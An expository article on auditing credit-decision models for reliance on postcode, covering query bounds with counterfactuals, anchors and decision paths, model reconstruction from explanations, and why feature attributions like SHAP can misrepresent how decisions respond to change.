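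The count of one query also leaves out the work of finding the nearest counterfactual, which the auditor has passed to the provider. For a linear model, the provider can use the formula above. The search is much harder for a tree ensemble, which combines the outputs of many decision trees. *Counterfactual Maps* (2026) reports that many methods for tree ensembles are heuristic, so they don't guarantee the nearest counterfactual and may fail to find one at all. An exact method called OCEAN takes seconds on forests of moderate size. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* compares exact solvers on ten datasets and finds that the best one depends on the conditions.

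### Anchors as extra labels

The auditor can use an anchor to label points without querying them. Yadav and colleagues add anchors to an existing algorithm that learns a linear classifier from labels alone. The algorithm tracks the weights consistent with the answers so far and approximates them by an ellipsoid. It chooses each new query to cut the ellipsoid in half across its widest direction.

In the version with anchors, the auditor also draws random points from each anchor, gives them the label of the applicant it submitted, and adds them to the data as if the provider had labelled them. Each point may rule out more weights without using a query. Once the estimate is accurate enough, the auditor checks the size of the postcode weight, as it would with labels alone.

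Some anchors reveal a lot about a linear model. The refused applicant's anchor from earlier was "income at most 1, debt at least 1, postcode between 0 and 1". It has no lower limit on income, so the income weight can't be negative. If it were, someone with a low enough income would get the loan. Similarly, the anchor has no upper limit on debt, so the debt weight can't be positive. An anchor with no limits on postcode would prove that the postcode weight is zero, and one query would settle the audit. This reasoning requires perfect precision, which Yadav and colleagues assume.

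Other anchors are true but add nothing. Suppose a lender looks only at income and refuses anyone below some unknown threshold. The auditor submits an income of 1, and the lender refuses. The anchor "income between 0 and 1" is true, but the auditor already knew that the lender would also refuse anyone with a lower income.

The same thing can happen with any number of features. Yadav and colleagues consider scores with no constant term, since an extra feature that always equals 1 can stand in for the constant. Multiplying all of an applicant's features by a positive number then multiplies the score by that number, so the decision stays the same for any weights. An anchor consisting of these multiples rules out the same weights as the applicant's own label. This anchor is a line rather than a box, but a box containing only the applicant would be just as uninformative.

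The guarantee for anchors is therefore the same as for labels alone, O(d log(2C/ε)) queries for a model with d features. Here C is the constant that limits how many pairs a small weight can make responsive. Yadav and colleagues sometimes write it as c, the letter they also use for an anchor's coverage.

C also affects how the bound grows with the number of features. The preprint's formula for C has one factor in the denominator that belongs in the numerator. With the correction, C is about 5.6 million for 20 features, which would more than triple the bound at a tolerance of 0.1%. C is this large mostly because of a loose step in the proof, which measures a thin slice of a ball by drawing a box around it. Using the widest possible slice instead gives a much smaller constant of about 0.4√d, or 1.8 for 20 features. With that constant, the bound stays close to d log(1/ε) even for large models.

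In 2023, Yadav and colleagues tested whether typical anchors do better than the worst case. They trained a linear classifier on each of three datasets to predict a different outcome: whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year (Adult), the type of forest cover (Covertype), and whether a borrower fails to pay (Credit Default). They then measured how many queries the auditor needed to estimate each classifier's weights. With up to 30 extra points from each anchor, the auditor reached a lower error on Adult with less than half as many queries. The number of queries also fell clearly on the other two datasets.

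Real anchors might save fewer queries than the artificial ones in this experiment. Yadav and colleagues drew a box of fixed volume around each query and kept only points with the same label as the query. A real auditor can't do this, because it doesn't know the points' labels unless the whole box is on one side of the boundary. The algorithm queries points on its current estimate of the boundary, so a box around one is likely to cross the true boundary. An anchor with perfect precision would have to be smaller or off to one side. The experiment also measured the error in the weights, so it doesn't show how many queries the auditor would need to reach a correct verdict.

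### Searching a decision tree by its paths

For a decision tree, Yadav and colleagues have the auditor collect paths until one contains the feature under audit, here postcode. The auditor starts with any applicant. If the applicant's path has no postcode test, the auditor picks a test on it at random and changes that feature so that the applicant takes the other branch. If the changed applicant would follow a path the auditor already has, the auditor draws random applicants until one would follow a new path. These checks use no queries, because the auditor can compare applicants with the known paths itself.

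The second example lender's tree first tests whether income is at least 2. If it is, the tree tests debt; if not, it tests postcode. Suppose the auditor starts with income 3, debt 1 and postcode 0. The path is "income at least 2, debt at most 3". If the auditor next lowers income to 1, the path is "income below 2, postcode below 1", and the auditor answers Yes after two queries. If the auditor raises debt to 4 instead, the new path also omits postcode. The third applicant must then have an income below 2, because the auditor already has both paths for incomes of at least 2.

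Each query reveals a new path through the tree, so the auditor needs at most as many queries as there are paths. If every test has two outcomes and the tree has V nodes, including the leaves where the decisions are, it has (V + 1)/2 leaves and one path to each. The auditor therefore has the whole tree after at most (V + 1)/2 queries, a bound that Yadav and colleagues state as O(V). The lender's tree has 3 tests and 4 leaves, so V is 7 and the auditor needs at most 4 queries. Under the theorem, any postcode test counts as proof of sensitivity, although a redundant test might not affect any decision.

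The bound doesn't depend on how many applicants follow each path. If the postcode matters only on a path that one applicant in a million follows, random pairs would take millions of queries to find it, while the path search would take at most (V + 1)/2.

An auditor usually doesn't know the size of the tree in advance. The published algorithm stops after a preset number of queries and answers No, which may be wrong if that number is too low. A safer stopping rule uses the paths the auditor already knows. When two applicants who differ only in postcode get different decisions, their paths must separate at a postcode test, so both paths contain one. If none of the known paths has a postcode test, both applicants must be on unknown paths. The model's sensitivity therefore can't exceed the share of applicants on unknown paths. With a tolerance of 1%, the auditor can safely answer No once the known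 paths cover 99% of applicants, even if hundreds of rare paths remain.

### Results on ten trees

Yadav and colleagues also tested the path search in 2023 on the same three datasets. They used scikit-learn to train trees with different depth limits on 80% of the data. They audited each tree 1,000 times for sensitivity to one feature: gender on Adult, the type of wilderness area on Covertype, and sex on Credit Default. For comparison, they ran random testing 1,000 times, stopping each run when it found a responsive pair. The table gives the average number of queries.

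| Dataset | Maximum depth | Nodes | Nodes that test the feature | Queries with paths | Queries with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 9 | 188 | 3 | 11 | 248 |
| Adult | 12 | 552 | 18 | 9 | 299 |
| Adult | 15 | 1,158 | 31 | 10 | 160 |
| Covertype | 7 | 119 | 9 | 2 | 17 |
| Covertype | 9 | 383 | 14 | 2 | 13 |
| Covertype | 12 | 1,625 | 34 | 2 | 11 |
| Covertype | 15 | 4,196 | 57 | 2 | 9 |
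| Credit Default | 9 | 234 | 3 | 17 | 176 |
| Credit Default | 12 | 629 | 6 | 36 | 276 |
| Credit Default | 15 | 1,030 | 20 | 54 | 905 |

Paths reduced the average number of queries by a factor of about 4 to 33. The saving was largest on the Adult tree of depth 12 and smallest on the deepest Covertype tree, where random testing was already quick.

The size of the tree alone doesn't predict the number of queries. On Adult, the tree grew sixfold in nodes between depths 9 and 15, but the average stayed at about 10 queries. The number of nodes that tested gender grew tenfold over the same range, which gave the auditor more chances to find one. On Credit Default, the tree grew about fourfold and the average number of queries tripled.

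All ten trees used the feature under audit, so the correct answer was always Yes, and the experiment doesn't show how many queries a No takes. To prove that a tree never tests a feature, the auditor needs to see every path. Some node counts in the table are even, which suggests that they exclude leaves, because a binary tree has an odd number of nodes when leaves are included. If so, a tree as large as the deepest Covertype tree has 4,197 paths, and a complete search would take as many queries. Random testing can limit the sensitivity to 1% with 598 queries, whatever the size of the tree. For a large tree that ignores the feature, random testing may therefore need fewer queries, unless a few paths account for most applicants.

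Yadav and colleagues tested only linear classifiers and single trees, trained on data in tables. They didn't run experiments with counterfactuals, or test forests or neural networks, whose explanations are harder to compute.

### Beyond linear models and single trees

Research on copying models has since used counterfactuals on more complex model classes. This research applies to audits because an auditor who has learned a model exactly needs no further queries. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) presents the first method that uses nearest counterfactuals to copy a decision tree or tree ensemble so that the labels match on every input. The method needed fewer queries than earlier attacks. Its theoretical guarantee is a competitive ratio, which compares its number of queries with that of the best possible strategy. An auditor could use such a copy to prove that a forest ignores postcodes,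 but the provider would have to find an exact nearest counterfactual for every query.

If the boundary is curved, a finite number of counterfactuals usually gives only an approximate copy. *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) studies how quickly the error falls as the number of counterfactuals grows. Its most precise result is for models with a convex boundary, which bulges in only one direction. Each nearest counterfactual gives a flat surface that touches the boundary, and adding more of these surfaces encloses the boundary more tightly. For ReLU networks, a common type of neural network, the paper proves only that the copy succeeds with a certain probability. It also gives approximate guarantees for counterfactuals that are not the nearest.

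An approximate copy can put an upper bound on a model's sensitivity but can't prove that the sensitivity is zero. Suppose the copy ignores postcodes and gives the wrong label to 0.5% of applicants. Each pair contains two applicants, so the copy is wrong about an applicant in at most 1% of pairs, and the original model's sensitivity is at most 1%. If an auditor of a neural network wants only this bound, copying the model saves queries only if a sufficiently accurate copy takes fewer than the 598 queries that the random test needs.

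## Can explanations reveal anything that labels cannot?

Some explanations depend only on the model's labels. Anyone who knew the label of every input could work out these explanations without the provider's help, so they can save queries but can't reveal anything that the full set of labels doesn't. Other explanations also depend on how the model arrives at its labels, and these can distinguish two models whose labels agree on every input.

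### Explanations that depend only on labels

A refused applicant's nearest counterfactual is the closest input that gets credit, so it depends only on labels. Two models that grant credit to the same inputs therefore have the same nearest counterfactual for that applicant, as long as the parties agree on how to break ties.

Whether a box is a valid anchor depends on the labels inside it and on the distribution that defines its precision, so if the distribution is known, two models with identical labels have the same valid anchors. But an applicant usually has many valid anchors, and the provider picks one. If it always picks the one with the largest coverage, the choice also depends only on the labels. If a provider with a decision tree returns the box defined by the applicant's path through the tree, the anchor is still valid, but the choice of box shows which features the tree tests.

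A counterfactual that isn't the nearest can also depend on more than labels. A provider might search by changing the applicant's features in whichever direction raises the score fastest. Two models that assign the same labels but different scores could then return different counterfactuals.

If an explanation depends only on labels, two models that give every input the same label also return the same explanations. The auditor can't tell them apart, even if only one has the property under audit. A property that can't be tested with labels alone therefore stays untestable when the provider adds true explanations of this type. For example, doubling every number in the lender's formula leaves the nearest counterfactuals unchanged, so counterfactuals can't show whether the postcode weight is 0.5 or 1.

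If an explanation depends only on a model's labels, the labels of all inputs would reveal everything it does. But nobody can collect all those labels when features take real values, so the explanation can still settle a testable question that an auditor could never settle with label queries. For example, one counterfactual can prove that a linear model's postcode weight is exactly zero, while any finite number of labels is also consistent with a tiny nonzero weight.

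### What an explanation costs in labels

When labels determine an explanation, the auditor can try to compute it from them instead of asking for it. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021), in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, worked out how many labels are needed to compute a certificate. A certificate is a set of features that nearly determines the label when those features are held at the applicant's values. It is a kind of anchor in which each feature is either fixed or completely free.

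The algorithm randomly redraws a few features of an input to estimate how often this changes the label. It finds the feature that would reduce these changes most if held fixed, fixes it at the applicant's value, and repeats the process with the remaining features. At the end, it draws random inputs that match the applicant on the fixed features and checks that nearly all of them get the applicant's label.

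The number of queries is polynomial in the number of features, the average size of the smallest perfect certificates, and the inverses of the permitted error and failure probability, but the polynomial has a high degree. One step of the proof uses a bound that grows as 1/ε⁹, where ε is an error rate, so halving ε multiplies that bound by 512. The guarantee covers only yes-or-no features and uniformly distributed inputs, and it holds for most inputs rather than all.

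Blanc and colleagues also show how the search method of Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced anchors, can go wrong. Suppose a model grants credit when exactly one of two features is present. Fixing either feature alone leaves the decision as uncertain as before, so a search that adds whichever feature improves precision most can't distinguish these two from the irrelevant ones. It may add every irrelevant feature before it has both relevant ones. If postcode were one of the irrelevant features, the anchor would be accurate, but an auditor who took its mention of postcode as proof that the model is sensitive to postcode would be wrong.

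*The Query Complexity of Certification* (2022) uses a counting argument to give a lower limit on the number of labels needed to find a certificate. Each label has two possible values, so q labels can lead to at most 2^q different answers. There are about 8 trillion ways to choose 5 features out of 1,000, so finding a 5-feature certificate can take at least 43 labels. This holds even for monotone models, in which switching a given feature from no to yes can only push the decision in one direction. According to *Certification with an NP Oracle* (2022), Gupta and Manoj have an algorithm for monotone models that uses the optimal number of queries. For these models, a truthful certificate may replace only dozens of labels, ignoring constant factors.

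Certificates with perfect precision are much harder to check for other models. If a certificate fixes 5 of 40 yes-or-no features, about 34 billion inputs match it, and an auditor who knows nothing else about the model would have to query them all to be sure. Reading the model's description might not help either. *Certification with an NP Oracle* notes that checking a certificate from the description is coNP-complete in general, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP.

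### Two trees with the same decisions

A decision path depends on the tree's structure as well as its decisions. Suppose one lender's tree has a single test and grants credit if income is at least 2. Another lender's tree first tests whether postcode is at least 1, then applies the same income test on both branches.

Both lenders refuse an applicant with income 1, debt 1 and postcode 0. The income-only tree gives the path "income below 2", while the postcode-first tree gives "postcode below 1, income below 2". An auditor who sees paths can therefore tell the trees apart with one query, but an auditor who sees only labels or nearest counterfactuals never can, because the trees give every applicant the same label. Neither tree has a responsive pair, so both have a postcode sensitivity of zero.

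The path auditor that Yadav and colleagues designed returns Yes for the postcode-first tree after one query. Their definition requires a No with certainty, because the sensitivity is zero. The proof in their preprint doesn't rule out this case. According to the proof, after V queries, where V is the number of nodes, the auditor has seen every path, so it has the exact tree and can give the correct answer. That would work if the auditor calculated its answer from the complete tree, but the published algorithm stops at the first path that tests the feature. The mistake didn't affect their experiments, because random testing found responsive pairs in all ten trees.

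The auditor can avoid the mistake without extra access. Each path describes a box of applicants, so the auditor can compare every box that gets credit with every box that doesn't. If two such boxes overlap on all features other than postcode, some applicant could move from one to the other by changing only the postcode, which gives a responsive pair. If the auditor has all the paths and no two boxes overlap this way, the answer is No. In the postcode-first tree, the boxes that get credit all require an income of at least 2 and the others all require less, so the auditor correctly answers No after four queries. The comparison uses no queries, so the limit of (V + 1)/2 still holds.

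### How common are redundant tests?

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, call a path redundant if it tests a feature that the prediction doesn't need, given the other tests on the path. They looked at published trees from algorithms designed to produce optimal, sparse trees and found that 55% to 75% of the paths were redundant. One path tested five features when two were enough.

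These figures don't show how often the path auditor would be wrong, because a feature that is redundant on one path may matter on another. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has at least one of ten warning signs, such as a past bankruptcy. A tree checks the signs one at a time, so some refused applicant passes the first nine tests and fails the tenth. The tenth sign alone is enough for refusal, so the other nine are redundant on that path. Yet each of the ten signs decides the outcome for some applicant. Izza and colleagues prove that every tree that represents this rule exactly has such a path.

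They also give fast algorithms that reduce a path to conditions that are enough for the prediction, all of which are needed. If the provider returned these reduced paths, the path auditor could safely stop at the first one that mentions postcode. Without the postcode condition, the remaining conditions would admit someone who gets the opposite decision. Changing only that person's postcode to meet the condition would give them the original decision, so the two versions are a responsive pair. The auditor also couldn't overlook a sensitive tree. If two applicants form a responsive pair, both of their reduced paths must mention postcode, because if either path left it out, both applicants would meet its conditions and get the same decision. The provider has to do the reduction, though, because it requires the whole tree.

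### What counts as using the postcode?

The postcode-first tree reads everyone's postcode, but nobody's decision depends on it. It would be allowed under a rule that postcodes must not affect decisions, but not under a rule that the lender must not consult them at all. Enforcing the second rule would require evidence about the computation.

*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) defines influence in terms of decisions for individual inputs. An input is influential if changing it alone can change the output, which is the same as having a responsive pair. The paper notes that a disparate treatment claim under US law involves showing that the protected attribute caused the decision, so a test with no effect would not be enough.

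Datta and colleagues look inside the program when the concern is a proxy, a feature that stands in for a protected one. In one of their examples, a bank infers race from zip codes and favours white applicants. To hide this, it also offers loans to people with little interest in borrowing, so that race and loan offers are no longer associated. Another bank selects zip codes that have no association with race. Its loan offers have none either, but it never infers anyone's race. They say it is difficult to tell these banks apart by measuring associations from outside. They therefore define proxy use as a step in the program whose result predicts the protected group and influences the output. They also prove that no definition based only on inputs and outputs can satisfy a set of requirements they consider natural.

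The companion paper, *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), defines a step as influential if, when its result is replaced with a free variable, changing that variable can change the output. In the postcode-first tree, changing the result of the postcode test can't change the output, because both branches apply the same income test. The tree therefore doesn't use the postcode in this sense.

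The definition can still separate models with identical decisions. Suppose a lender grants credit when

2·income − debt + 0.5·postcode − 0.5·postcode − 3 ≥ 0.

The two postcode terms cancel, so postcode doesn't affect anyone's decision. But if a free variable replaces only the first term, changing that variable can change the decision, so the first term is influential. If postcode also predicted race, the formula would count as proxy use, while the same formula without the two terms would not. Label queries can't distinguish the two formulas, but it is hard to see why a regulator concerned with decisions would need to.

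### Gradients and scores

A gradient lists how fast the model's score changes with each feature. It is (2, −1, 0.5) for the original lending formula and (4, −2, 1) for the formula with every number doubled. One gradient therefore reveals the exact postcode weight, which no number of labels can.

Gradients can mislead an auditor in the same way as decision paths. Suppose a lender's score is (2·income − debt − 3)·(1 + postcode²), and it grants credit when the score is at least 0. The second factor is always positive, so postcode never changes the decision. Yet for an applicant with income 1, debt 1 and postcode 1, the gradient of the score with respect to postcode is −4. Postcode's effect on the score could matter to customers if the lender also used the score to set interest rates, but the auditor would then be auditing the rate as well as the decision.

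In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) studied how quickly gradients reveal a whole model. Their main theorem concerns neural networks with one layer of h hidden units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs, then outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network's output is a weighted sum of the units' outputs. The gradient stays the same as long as no unit switches between zero and positive output.

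The algorithm searches along a random line for places where the gradient changes. If only one unit switches there, the difference between the gradients on either side gives that unit's weights, except for their sign. The algorithm repeats this for each unit, then uses 2h queries to work out the signs. In total, it uses on the order of h log h queries, regardless of the number of input features. The theorem assumes that the units' weight vectors are linearly independent. The algorithm has a small probability of failing, and it reports when it does.

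Milli and colleagues compare this with learning from the network's numerical output, or score, which takes on the order of d·h queries, where d is the number of features. For 784 features and 100 hidden units, that is about 78,400 queries, compared with about 460 using gradients, ignoring constant factors. This comparison does not include label queries. An auditor who sees scores can estimate a gradient with about d queries by changing each feature slightly and measuring how the score changes. Gradients therefore let that auditor learn faster, but they give an auditor who sees only labels a new kind of information.

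Milli and colleagues also ran experiments on image classifiers in 2018. On handwritten digits, they needed 10 gradient queries to copy a convolutional network to 95% accuracy, compared with 1,000 score queries. On a dataset of colour images, the same type of network took 100 gradient queries instead of 10,000 score queries, but the saving was only about tenfold for two larger networks. Averaging the gradients over noisy versions of each image, a common way to produce clearer explanations, made almost no difference. The experiments measured accuracy on test images, so they don't show that the copies matched the originals on every input.

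Gradients and paths still don't reveal whether a provider trained on a particular person's data, since even a model's full parameters can't show that.

### Causal questions about applicants

A responsive pair shows the effect of changing only the postcode on an applicant's form. Some notions of fairness depend on what would have happened if the applicant had actually lived somewhere else, which could also have changed their income. Kilbertus and colleagues define proxy discrimination using causal graphs, which show which quantities affect which others. Datta and colleagues mention this work, but they don't need such a graph because they consider only effects within the program.

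Suppose the income-only lender refuses an applicant with income 1.5 and postcode 0, and incomes are higher in district 1. If jobs in district 1 pay one unit more, the applicant would have earned 2.5 there and got the loan. If district 1 merely attracts people who already earn more, the applicant would still have earned 1.5 there and been refused. Both possibilities can fit exactly the same data on incomes and postcodes.

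The lender's model is also the same in both cases, including its labels, paths, scores and gradients. Even an auditor with a complete copy of the model and everyone's applications couldn't tell which case was true. The auditor would need evidence about why incomes differ between the districts, for example from a scheme that randomly moved families from one to the other.

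## Do feature attributions show how a model responds to change?

An auditor who worries about postcodes usually wants to know what happens to a decision when the postcode changes, which a feature attribution may not show. SHAP and Integrated Gradients compare the applicant with a baseline that may be far away, so the attribution can be the same whether a small change in postcode would help the applicant, harm them or do nothing. Even so, a high Shapley value for age or race is usually read as a sign that the feature significantly influences the outcome, which may raise ethical or legal concerns (*SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, 2025).

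### Comparing an applicant with a baseline

Suppose a lender's score is 2·income + income·postcode². An applicant with income 1 and postcode 1 scores 3, and a baseline applicant with 0 for both features scores 0. An attribution method divides the difference of 3 between the two features.

SHAP changes the features from the baseline values to the applicant's values one at a time, in every possible order. If income changes first, it raises the score from 0 to 2, and postcode then adds 1. If postcode changes first, it adds nothing, because income is still 0, and income then adds 3. SHAP averages the two orders, which gives 2.5 to income and 0.5 to postcode.

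Integrated Gradients moves both features from 0 to 1 together. When both equal t, the score rises at a rate of 2 + t² per unit of income and 2t² per unit of postcode. Integrating these rates from t = 0 to t = 1 attributes about 2.33 to income and 0.67 to postcode.

Both methods are complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline's. They are also linear, so the attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of the attributions for each. The lender's score is the sum of 2·income and income·postcode². SHAP attributes 2 to income and 0 to postcode for the first term, and 0.5 to each for the second, which gives the totals of 2.5 and 0.5 above.

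SHAP's baseline is usually a population, not a single person. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) explains that the method fills in missing features by sampling rows from a background dataset, and that this sampling is one reason repeated explanations of the same decision can differ.

Many credit scores award points for each feature and add them up. For such a model, the SHAP value of postcode is the points the applicant gets for their postcode minus the population average. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) restates this known result. Integrated Gradients subtracts the points for the baseline postcode instead. Neither number depends on the points the applicant would get at a nearby postcode.

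### The same attributions, opposite behaviour

Three lenders award the following points for postcode, with straight lines between the values shown. They treat income and debt identically.

| Lender | Postcode 0 | Postcode 4 | Postcode 5 | Postcode 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rising | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Falling | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

An applicant at postcode 5 has a total score of −0.3 with all three lenders, so all three refuse. With postcode 0 as the baseline, the attribution for postcode is 1 for every lender, and the attributions for income and debt also match across lenders. But if the applicant moved to postcode 6, the flat lender would still refuse, the rising lender would grant the loan, and the falling lender would refuse by a wider margin.

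Changing the baseline to the population average doesn't prevent this. As long as some people live outside postcodes 4 to 6, one can adjust the points awarded there until all three lenders have the same average, without changing the points near the applicant. The same kind of adjustment can produce any other attribution. For example, if the rising lender also awarded 1 point at postcode 0, the attribution against a baseline of postcode 0 would be 0, even though the lender's score rises steeply around the applicant.

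Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turned this idea into a theorem about every complete and linear method. An auditor looks at the attribution for one input and applies some rule to decide whether the model has a given behaviour near that input. The rule's sensitivity is its lowest probability of a Yes among models that have the behaviour. (This is a detection rate, unrelated to the model's feature sensitivity.) Its specificity is its lowest probability of a No among models that don't. For rich enough classes of model, the theorem states that

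specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

The proof needs only two models that behave differently near the input but have the same attribution, such as the flat and rising lenders. The rule receives the same number for both, so it answers Yes with the same probability q. Its sensitivity is therefore at most q and its specificity at most 1 − q, so their sum is at most 1. A biased coin achieves a sum of 1 without using the attribution. A rule that catches every rising lender with 90% probability must also flag some flat lender at least 90% of the time.

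Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to recourse, which means telling people what they could change to get a different decision. The three lenders above have the same attributions, but the correct advice about moving to postcode 6 differs between them. Bilodeau and colleagues also apply the theorem to spurious features, such as a hospital's label on an X-ray, which predict the outcome in the training data for reasons that won't hold elsewhere. Someone checking whether a model relies on the label wants to know whether changing the label changes the output, but the attribution can be large when the output stays the same or zero when it changes.

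Recourse is also a problem for methods that are not complete and linear. Fokkema and colleagues (2023) proved that no single attribution method can always point towards a successful change and also be robust, meaning that similar applicants get similar attributions. Suppose a lender refuses people at postcodes between 4 and 6 and accepts everyone else. An applicant at 4.1 should move down and one at 5.9 should move up. If the sign of the attribution gives the direction, it has to change somewhere in between, either by jumping, which is not robust, or by passing through zero, where it gives no direction. Fokkema and colleagues suggest letting the method return several attributions for one applicant, so that it could recommend both directions.

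### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem requires a class of models rich enough to contain the altered versions. Neural networks easily satisfy this, according to Bilodeau and colleagues, but linear models don't. In a linear model, the attribution is the postcode weight times the applicant's distance from the baseline. An auditor who knows the applicant's postcode and the baseline postcode can divide the attribution by that distance to get the exact weight. Attributions can therefore answer questions about change if the auditor knows that the lender's model is linear.

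The theorem also concerns behaviour near one input. A nonzero attribution can still prove that the model's score depends on the feature somewhere, because SHAP in its usual form and Integrated Gradients both give zero to a feature the model ignores. An auditor of decisions needs more than this, since a feature such as postcode can change a score without ever changing a decision.

Even this inference fails for conditional SHAP. The usual version of SHAP, called marginal or interventional, draws missing features from the population without regard to the known ones. Conditional SHAP draws them from people who share the applicant's known features. Suppose a lender looks only at income, and everyone in district 1 is rich while everyone in district 0 is poor. The postcode then reveals the income, so conditional SHAP divides the credit equally between income and postcode, although the lender never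 reads the postcode.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove their result about SHAP only for the marginal version, but switching to the conditional version doesn't solve a related problem, which is that retraining a model can reverse the ranking of two correlated features. In *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), when both features had the same true effect, their order reversed in nearly 50% of comparisons under both types of SHAP tested. The paper also proves that conditional SHAP can't avoid such reversals in this symmetric case, though it may settle the order when the effects differ. These reversals matter more to a scientist who wants to learn about the world than to an auditor with one deployed model, since two trained models may really use the features differently.

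The inputs in the theorem are continuous, so a model can be altered at inputs away from the applicant's. Yes-or-no features don't allow this, but SHAP can fail with them too. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example that can be recast as a lender scoring people on two features, job and district. Anyone with a job scores 1. Without a job, people in district 0 score −0.5 and people in district 1 score 1.5. All four combinations are equally common, so the average score is 0.75.

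Suppose an applicant has a job and lives in district 1. Losing the job would change their score, but changing district alone would not. If SHAP reveals the job first, the expected score goes from 0.75 to 1, and the district then adds nothing. If it reveals the district first, the expected score goes from 0.75 to 1.25, and the job then lowers it to 1. The district gets an average credit of 0.25. The job gets the average of 0.25 and −0.25, which is 0, even though it is the only feature that matters for this applicant. Conditional SHAP gives the same numbers because the features are independent here. *The Explanation Game* (2025) constructs a similar model with four features, choosing the outputs so that the influential features score zero.

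Létoffé and colleagues blame the quantity that SHAP averages, not Shapley's method of dividing credit. They replace the expected score with a function based on whether fixing a set of features guarantees the prediction. If this function is 1 when the set guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise, the job in the example gets an attribution of 1 and the district gets 0.

This corrected score would be useful to someone auditing a classifier's decisions. A positive score for postcode means that some set of features that includes postcode guarantees the decision, but the same set without postcode does not. A responsive pair must then exist, as it must when a reduced decision path mentions postcode. But the score depends only on labels, and computing it may require checking a huge number of inputs. With 20 features, there are about a million sets to consider.

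### Typical models

An impossibility theorem about the worst case doesn't show that attributions mislead for most models people train, or how often they mislead when nobody designed the model to make them misleading.

A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how often an attribution and the effect of a small change have opposite signs. Suppose a model has one feature, the distance from the baseline to the input is divided into two equal stretches, and the model's slope on each stretch is drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero. The attribution depends on the total rise over both stretches, while the effect of a small change to the input depends only on the second. Their signs disagree when the slopes have opposite signs and the first is steeper, which happens a quarter of the time. With ten stretches, they disagree about 40% of the time, because the last stretch contributes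 less to the total. Trained models aren't random in this way, however. If a lender's score always rises with income, an attribution measured from a lower-income baseline has the correct sign.

The January 2024 version of *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* also reports experiments on trained neural networks, in which SHAP and Integrated Gradients often did little better than guessing when used for recourse or to detect spurious features. The failures are therefore unlikely to be limited to specially constructed models, but the experiments don't give an error rate for other datasets or for a real lender.

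### Asking about smaller changes

Bilodeau and colleagues use the gradient as a contrast. It gives the rate at which the score changes at the applicant's own position, and it is neither complete nor a comparison with a baseline. It can be used to predict the effect of sufficiently small changes correctly. At postcode 5 it distinguishes the three lenders, whose slopes are 0, 0.5 and −0.5.

How small the change has to be depends on how quickly the slope can vary. Suppose the slope for postcode is 0.5 and can't change by more than 0.1 per unit. Then any increase of less than 5 units raises the score, because the slope stays positive over that range. If the slope could change by 10 per unit, the auditor could rely on it for only 0.05 of a unit. Without a limit on how quickly the slope can vary, the auditor can't rely on it over any distance, and the gradient at one input doesn't provide that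 limit. Gradients at many inputs can reveal more about the model, as the work on copying neural networks from gradients shows.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of deciding exactly what change matters, then evaluating the model repeatedly on changed inputs. To find out how the three lenders treat postcodes near 5, an auditor who sees scores could submit the applicant with postcodes 4, 5 and 6. To cover the values in between, the auditor needs a limit on how fast the score can change, known as a Lipschitz bound. If the score can't change by more than 1 per unit of postcode, ten evaluations at 4.1, 4.3 and so on up to 5.9 determine the score to within 0.1 everywhere from 4 to 6, because every postcode in that range is within 0.1 of one of them.

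When only one feature changes, the auditor needs few evaluations, however many other features the model has. But if all the features may change together, the auditor has to evaluate every combination of their values, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features. Ten values for each of ten features make ten billion combinations. For a model with hundreds of features, the auditor would have to restrict the question to a few of them or accept a statistical answer.

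The guarantee requires real-valued outputs, so labels alone aren't enough. If an auditor sees a score of −0.3 and knows that the score changes by at most 1 per unit of postcode, they can conclude that changing the postcode by less than 0.3 wouldn't get this applicant the loan. The label "refused" doesn't support that conclusion, because the score might be −0.01. Labels can still reveal a responsive pair if two of the evaluated postcodes get different decisions. If they all get the same decision, an auditor with only labels can test random pairs instead, which doesn't require a limit on how fast the score changes.

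An auditor who receives attributions can also use this approach, because completeness lets them recover the score from each explanation. They can request explanations for the changed inputs and compare the recovered scores. This shows how the score changes without relying on how SHAP divided it between features.

### What many attributions can prove

The impossibility theorem covers a verdict based on one input, but an auditor can collect attributions for many inputs. In the example with jobs and districts, the job gets an attribution of zero for the applicant in district 1 and 0.5 for an applicant who has a job and lives in district 0. The second attribution shows that the model uses the job feature.

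People who use SHAP often average the absolute values over a dataset and discard features with a low average. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that this can discard a feature the model depends on. Its counterexample is a function of two features, with data that form a ring. The function depends on the first feature, but that feature's SHAP value is exactly zero at every point on the ring. This can happen because SHAP also evaluates the model on combinations of features that never occur in the data, and the outputs there can cancel out the feature's effect in the SHAP value.

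A smaller example shows the cancellation. Suppose half the population is poor and lives in district 0, and the other half is rich and lives in district 1. The lender's scores are:

| | District 0 | District 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0 | 0.5 |
| Rich | 1 | 0.5 |

To explain the score of a poor person in district 0, SHAP starts from the average score, 0.25. Revealing the district first raises the expected score to 0.5, because SHAP fills in poor and rich equally often. Revealing income first leaves it at 0.25, and revealing the district then lowers it to 0. The district's SHAP value is the average of its two effects, +0.25 and −0.25, so it is 0. It is also 0 for a rich person in district 1, the only other kind of person in the data. But if the lender grants credit at a score of 0.4 or higher, it refuses a poor person in district 0 and would accept the same person in district 1.

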